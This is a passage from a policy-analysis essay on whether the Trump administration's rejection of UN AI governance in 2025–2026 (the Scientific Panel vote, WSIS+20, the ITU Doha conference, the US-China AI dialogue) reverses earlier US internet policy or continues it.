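Lovelace, an American diplomat quoted by the Inquirer, also said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to influence by authoritarian regimes. Lovelace objected as well to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel.

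No nationality can hold more than two of the 40 seats, which partly addresses the first complaint by limiting the number of Chinese and Russian members. The limit does not guarantee that those members are independent of their governments, which was Ukraine's worry about the Russian nominee.

The complaint about transparency has some merit. Guterres said that the 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's own technology office. The rules required an open call and the disclosure of conflicts of interest. But the UN's own institutions carried out the review, and the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a state could not vote against a single candidate. Britain supported the Panel but still urged its members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreement. These are reasons to improve the selection process, but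 they don't affect whether the UN may have a panel.

### New Delhi, Geneva and New York

Eight days after the vote, Kratsios told an AI summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). That sentence left out the earlier reference to international bodies asserting centralised control, though he went on to warn against "bureaucracies and centralised control". The rejection as he worded it has no obvious limit and, taken literally, would cover the international AI governance that diplomats were to advocate under the Action Plan.

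New India Abroad's *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) reported that Kratsios instead offered "real AI sovereignty" built on the American technology stack, meaning the chips, models and software that make up an AI system. A country that accepted would be free of UN rules but would depend on American suppliers and, through them, on American export policy.

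The White House's Action Plan shows how much that dependence could matter. It proposed that allies adopt American export controls on sensitive technology. If allies sold rivals what the United States withheld, it recommended secondary tariffs and a rule extending American controls to some goods made abroad. These proposals show that the administration was willing to constrain other countries' AI policies when it set the terms itself. They don't contradict sovereignty in the legal sense, because a government is entitled to set conditions on its own exports.

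The Dialogue held its first full meeting in Geneva in July 2026, where governments considered the Panel's preliminary report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described its mandate there as "strictly scientific, non-political", and said its task was to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. But ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* quotes Bengio, by then one of the Panel's co-chairs, as saying that the world needed "a coordinated international and democratic approach". An American critic could fairly call this a political view. His statement committed no government to anything, but a panel whose co-chair calls for international coordination will find it harder to persuade Washington that it is neutral.

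In New York in the week of 22 September 2026, Trump denounced a "globalist scheme of control", and Kratsios warned the Security Council against drift toward global governance. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI companies, asked the Council for shared safety standards. Their request weakened the suggestion that international rules mainly serve America's rivals. It did not entirely contradict Kratsios's argument a year earlier that international control would stifle innovation, because shared standards need not involve a central regulator.

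### Is it overreach?

The charge of overreach has a legal part, about the UN's mandate, and a practical part, about what the new bodies can do.

The legal part of the American argument is weak. The UN Charter lets the General Assembly discuss any matter within the Charter's scope, commission studies to promote economic and social cooperation, and create subsidiary bodies. The American list of the UN's core missions left out economic and social cooperation, which has been part of the UN's work since 1945, but included human rights, one of the Dialogue's assigned subjects.

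Under resolution 79/325, the Panel cannot make rules, inspect a company, demand data or tell a government what to do. The Dialogue produces a non-binding summary by its co-chairs. Neither can directly "regulate or stifle" anything.

The better argument for the American position is about what these bodies might lead to. The consultations planned for 2027 are meant to get governments to agree on priorities for AI governance, and that agreement will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. Negotiators considered a more formal outcome in drafts that they discarded, and they could propose one again. In September 2025, Guterres urged governments to use the Dialogue "to shape inclusive human rights based global norms", which is more ambitious than Gill's description of it as a platform for cooperation. Such norms can influence national laws and company policies without being binding, and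 the Assembly can adopt further recommendations over American objections.

That is a reason to watch the process, and perhaps to resist particular proposals, but it does not make the present bodies an overreach. Governments could turn them into a regulator that binds the United States only through a treaty, which Washington could decline to join, or a Security Council decision, which it could veto. The Assembly may also decide at the review whether the Panel and the Dialogue should continue. By staying away from the Dialogue's launch, American officials gave up an early chance to shape it.

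## Is the rejection of UN AI governance a reversal or an old policy applied to AI?

The second Trump administration kept most of the internet policy it inherited. On 9 April 2025, its delegation spoke in Geneva at the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which tracks how governments carry out the WSIS agreements. The delegation addressed WSIS+20, the twenty-year review that the General Assembly was due to finish that December. In *Review of the 20-year implementation of WSIS outcomes* (2025), the United States called the multistakeholder model "the key ingredient in the success of WSIS" and asked the UN to extend the IGF's mandate, which was about to expire. It wanted WSIS to promote voluntary guidelines and warned that "a regulatory approach centralized in the United Nations" would reduce sovereignty and hold back innovation.

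Kratsios made much the same argument about AI to the Security Council five months later. Officials were already making this argument about digital technology in general before the Assembly created the Scientific Panel or the Global Dialogue.

Other parts of the April statement were new. The United States would no longer affirm the UN's Sustainable Development Goals "as a matter of course", and it objected to references to climate change and to diversity programmes. It was still neutral on the Global Digital Compact, asking only that the UN's digital processes, including the Compact, avoid duplication and new costs.

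The Atlantic Council's *How the US retreat from the UN endangers the future of internet* argued that the new parts of US policy undermined the old one, support for the multistakeholder model. Many developing countries value the model only if the internet helps them develop, and some have long regarded it as a cover for Western dominance. A government that defends the model while turning away from development confirms their suspicion, which benefits China and Russia.

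### The December reservations

On 17 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the WSIS+20 outcome without a vote, as resolution 80/173. The resolution still reaffirmed multistakeholder internet governance and made the IGF permanent, which was more than the United States had asked for in April. Governments did not all mean the same thing by multistakeholder governance. India welcomed the permanent IGF but stressed "the primary role of states" in global decisions, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025).

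In an explanation of position just before the adoption, the American delegate said the United States had not called a vote but had reservations, above all about international organisations "setting a standard that legitimizes international governance of the Internet". The delegate opposed the text's references to the Compact, to the 2024 summit that adopted it and to the Scientific Panel, then said that the United States "strongly supports a multi-stakeholder model of Internet governance".

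The objection to "international governance" is broader than anything in the older policy. US officials preferred ICANN to government control, and ICANN makes rules for the whole world. The delegate probably meant governance by governments, having endorsed the multistakeholder model in the same statement. But taken literally, the phrase could also cover the IGF, which the delegate did not mention. The United States dissociated itself from "any language" contrary to its stated positions without listing the paragraphs it meant, so other governments cannot tell exactly which parts of the outcome it accepts.

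The US delegate also dismissed a fellowship and research programme on AI as "more bureaucracy", while India thought it could be a "game-changer" for poorer countries. The United States had backed this kind of help in both General Assembly resolutions of 2024, so dismissing the programme was a change of position, but on a matter that has little to do with who regulates AI.

Between April and December, the United States barely changed its position on the internet but went from neutral to opposed on the Compact. Resolution 79/325 and Kratsios's speech both came during that period.

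### The ITU in Doha

The ITU's plenipotentiary conference, held in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, tested both policies at once. Member states meet there every four years to set the agency's mandate and elect its leaders. Before the conference, the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) warned that some states might use it to extend the ITU's authority over the internet, or to reopen the telecommunications treaty that had divided governments in Dubai in 2012. The society, a non-profit organisation that supports open internet standards, opposed both.

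The American position on the ITU itself was conservative. In *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026), submitted in March, the United States asked for no changes to the agency's constitution and convention, to preserve their "fundamental stability".

On AI, the United States proposed rewriting Resolution 214, the text that governs the ITU's work on the subject, according to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, an article by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski. The American amendments would delete references to shared concerns about AI and prohibit ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. They would also replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology. The change of name followed from a September instruction to the State Department's international organisations bureau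 to use the new term in all its communications, according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (2026). Rutkowski described the five other proposals on the resolution, one of them from China, India and Viet Nam, as modest.

The United States had helped write Resolution 214, which it now wanted to cut down. According to Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, the first Trump administration was among the governments that proposed giving the ITU a formal mandate on AI at the 2018 plenipotentiary, but governments could not agree on its scope. *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022), by Canada and the United States, became one of the drafts behind Resolution 214. *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (2024), by Australia, Canada and the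 United States, proposed a further resolution on technical standards.

The 2026 amendments seem to have imposed a new limit, since governments rarely need to prohibit work that nobody has authorised. Thomas-Greenfield had also wanted the 2024 resolution to amplify the ITU's work on AI. The two later drafts dealt with AI in connection with telecommunications, however, so an American official could argue that the amendments only spelled out an existing limit.

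What happened to the amendments is not public. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported that the ITU has restricted the provisional texts to authorised users. It also reported that 158 of the ITU's 194 members signed the results, and that priorities for the next four years include AI standards for security and interoperability.

In the ITU elections, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, won a second term as secretary-general unopposed, and the United States won seats on the governing council and on the board that settles disputes over radio spectrum and satellites. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Alexander (2026) saw Europe and the Trump administration cooperating at the ITU despite strained relations elsewhere, and wrote that on internet governance the United States, "overall, has prevailed". Alexander, who ran the handover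 of the IANA functions for the US government, credits that handover with much of the success.

### Cooperation outside the UN's new bodies

The administration has not refused all international work on AI. Trump's proposal to use AI to verify the Biological Weapons Convention would give that treaty the verification system it has always lacked. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of partner countries that signed a non-binding declaration on securing the supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips. Australia, Israel and South Korea were among the first to join. Two months later all three backed the European Union's statement welcoming the Scientific Panel, so they evidently saw no conflict between joining Pax Silica and supporting the panel.

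In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but was discussing with other countries whether to coordinate on cyberattacks, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. Helberg added that the administration had not yet decided what to do, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*.

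The United States has agreed to work directly with China on AI. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a dialogue with China "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' announcements side by side, and they match almost word for word, except that the Chinese one has "AI" where the American one has "SI". Economic officials had earlier discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

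The announcement came three days after Trump's "globalist scheme" speech to the General Assembly, in which he also compared warnings about AI safety to warnings about climate change, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). An exchange of views on risks and benefits is still close to what the UN's Global Dialogue offers, but this one involves only two governments, excludes companies and civil society, and lets either government leave.

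### Three dates compared

| | Proposal | What the United States did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, Dubai | A revised telecommunications treaty, with a non-binding resolution on the internet | Refused to sign | Member states should not determine internet policy |
| 2024, New York | The Global Digital Compact, which called for an AI panel and a dialogue | Joined the consensus and recorded its understanding of the text | The Compact created no new obligations, and no UN office for AI was needed |
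| 2026, New York | The appointment of 40 experts to the Scientific Panel | Requested a vote and voted no | The Panel and the Dialogue were an overreach of the UN's mandate |

The US reasons for its 2012 and 2026 decisions look alike, since both are about keeping the UN out of governing a technology. The decisions themselves are less alike, because the United States rejected a treaty in 2012 and a list of scientists in 2026.

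### Continuity

The case for continuity begins with the long bipartisan opposition to UN control of the internet. Before the Dubai conference, Kramer said that the United States would resist widening the telecommunications rules in any way that helped governments censor content, according to Converge Digest. The Biden administration applied the policy to AI in 2024, when it resisted new UN bodies. The argument also assumes that the Trump administration is objecting to the same thing, international bodies gaining control of a technology. If so, mostly the tone changed after January 2025.

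Alexander's account of American success at the ITU gives this reading some support, though it concerns the internet, not AI. The April 2025 statement supports it more directly, because in it the administration both defended the multistakeholder model and attacked centralised UN regulation.

The case for continuity is weakest where it assumes that the American objection has stayed the same. American officials used to distinguish between UN bodies with decision-making power and those that only held discussions. They accepted the IGF in 2005 because it had no oversight function, and neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has one. Applying the 2005 policy to AI would have meant insisting on limits to the Panel and then letting it go ahead, which is roughly what American diplomats did in 2024.

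The US position in Dubai gives some support to the view that the rejection is an old policy applied to AI. Kramer objected even to the non-binding resolution because of the impression it would leave of the ITU's role. A UN panel on AI might leave a similar impression, and governments in the Assembly appoint its members. But the same objection would surely apply to a permanent UN forum on internet governance, and the United States asked for that forum's mandate to continue.

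If the United States were only applying an old policy to AI, it would oppose UN authority over both the internet and AI, tolerate UN discussion of both, and act much the same under either party. Its conduct at WSIS+20 mostly fits that pattern, but its absence from the Dialogue's launch in September 2025 and its vote in February 2026 do not.

### Break

The main evidence for a change of policy in 2025 is that the United States had led the Assembly's first resolution on AI and then accepted the Compact that promised the Panel. Less than two years after that resolution, it voted against the Panel, in opposition to its close allies. The United States had also offered ICANN as an alternative to UN control of the internet, but for AI it offers American technology and has proposed no multistakeholder body.

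*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026), written during the Assembly's September meetings, described the White House and its allies as "lonely" in insisting that AI development accelerate without ground rules from governments. A year earlier, CSIS saw a narrower break, between the Action Plan and Kratsios's speech.

The lack of an ICANN for AI does not distinguish the present administration from Biden's, which did not propose one either. It is also not clear that AI needs one. The internet needs a master list so that a domain name refers to the same machine everywhere, but companies can train and sell AI models without any shared list. But US policy has changed since 2024, when American officials wanted companies and civil society consulted on common principles for AI. The present administration has shown little interest in agreeing on such principles at the UN.

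The United States has not abandoned the UN's other digital work, which is evidence against a general break with UN digital governance. It did not ask for a vote on the WSIS+20 outcome in December 2025, and in November 2026 it was campaigning for seats at the ITU. The best dated evidence for a break concerns only AI: the February vote, and the proposal to take governance and ethics out of an ITU resolution that the United States had helped to write. A break on AI alone would still be a reversal, but it would not explain why the same officials kept treating the internet differently.

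### Advantage

One explanation is that the United States chooses venues that suit its interests. American companies lead in AI, so rules made by 193 governments with one vote each would probably bind them more than their rivals. Washington favours venues where it can veto, set the terms or leave, because it has most influence there. Multistakeholder governance appealed to it because ICANN was a private body in California and American companies were well placed to take part.

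A good deal of evidence supports this reading, from American control of the root zone to the export controls that the Action Plan asks allies to adopt. The agreement with China is the hardest event to explain under the other readings. American diplomats had said they would not cede authority over AI to bodies open to authoritarian influence, and then set up a dialogue with the most powerful authoritarian government, with no other stakeholders present. Strictly speaking, they ceded no authority, but if they had objected to governments discussing AI without companies and civil society, or to China's presence, they would probably not have chosen that format.

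The ITU is a harder case, because the United States can be outvoted there too. It remains a member because the ITU coordinates the radio spectrum and satellite orbits that American companies need. Alexander notes that decisions by the ITU's radio board affect billions of dollars of commercial and national security infrastructure.

The 2016 handover of the root zone counts against the view that US policy was a pursuit of advantage. The United States gave up a power that no other government could have taken from it, and received nothing tangible in return. One can reply that the handover was shrewd. Alexander thinks it "defanged" the charge that the US government controlled the internet. But if keeping the root zone in 2005 and giving it up in 2016 both count as pursuing advantage, almost any decision would, and the view predicts very little.

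This reading also has to assume that officials judge their advantage well. Tech Policy Press' *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI* argued in July 2026 that governance happens in standards bodies when treaties aren't possible, and that China understands this and has organised itself at the ITU. Before the Doha conference, CEPA's *Why the Next UN Tech Election Matters* warned that if the United States reflexively rejected certain phrases, it would find itself "out of the conversation". On that view, staying away from the Dialogue or fighting over the name of the technology wastes influence. That doesn't refute the reading, since governments can misjudge their interests, but it means one cannot infer the motive from the results.

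The interests of American companies and the US government also do not always coincide. Export controls reduce American chip makers' sales, so a policy designed to leave companies as free as possible would not include them. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for shared safety standards, which the White House opposes but which a policy designed to please the leading AI companies might have included. The reading is easier to defend if it refers to the government's own freedom. Since 2025 the government has accepted arrangements on AI that it can run, veto or leave, whether or not companies and civil society have a place in them.
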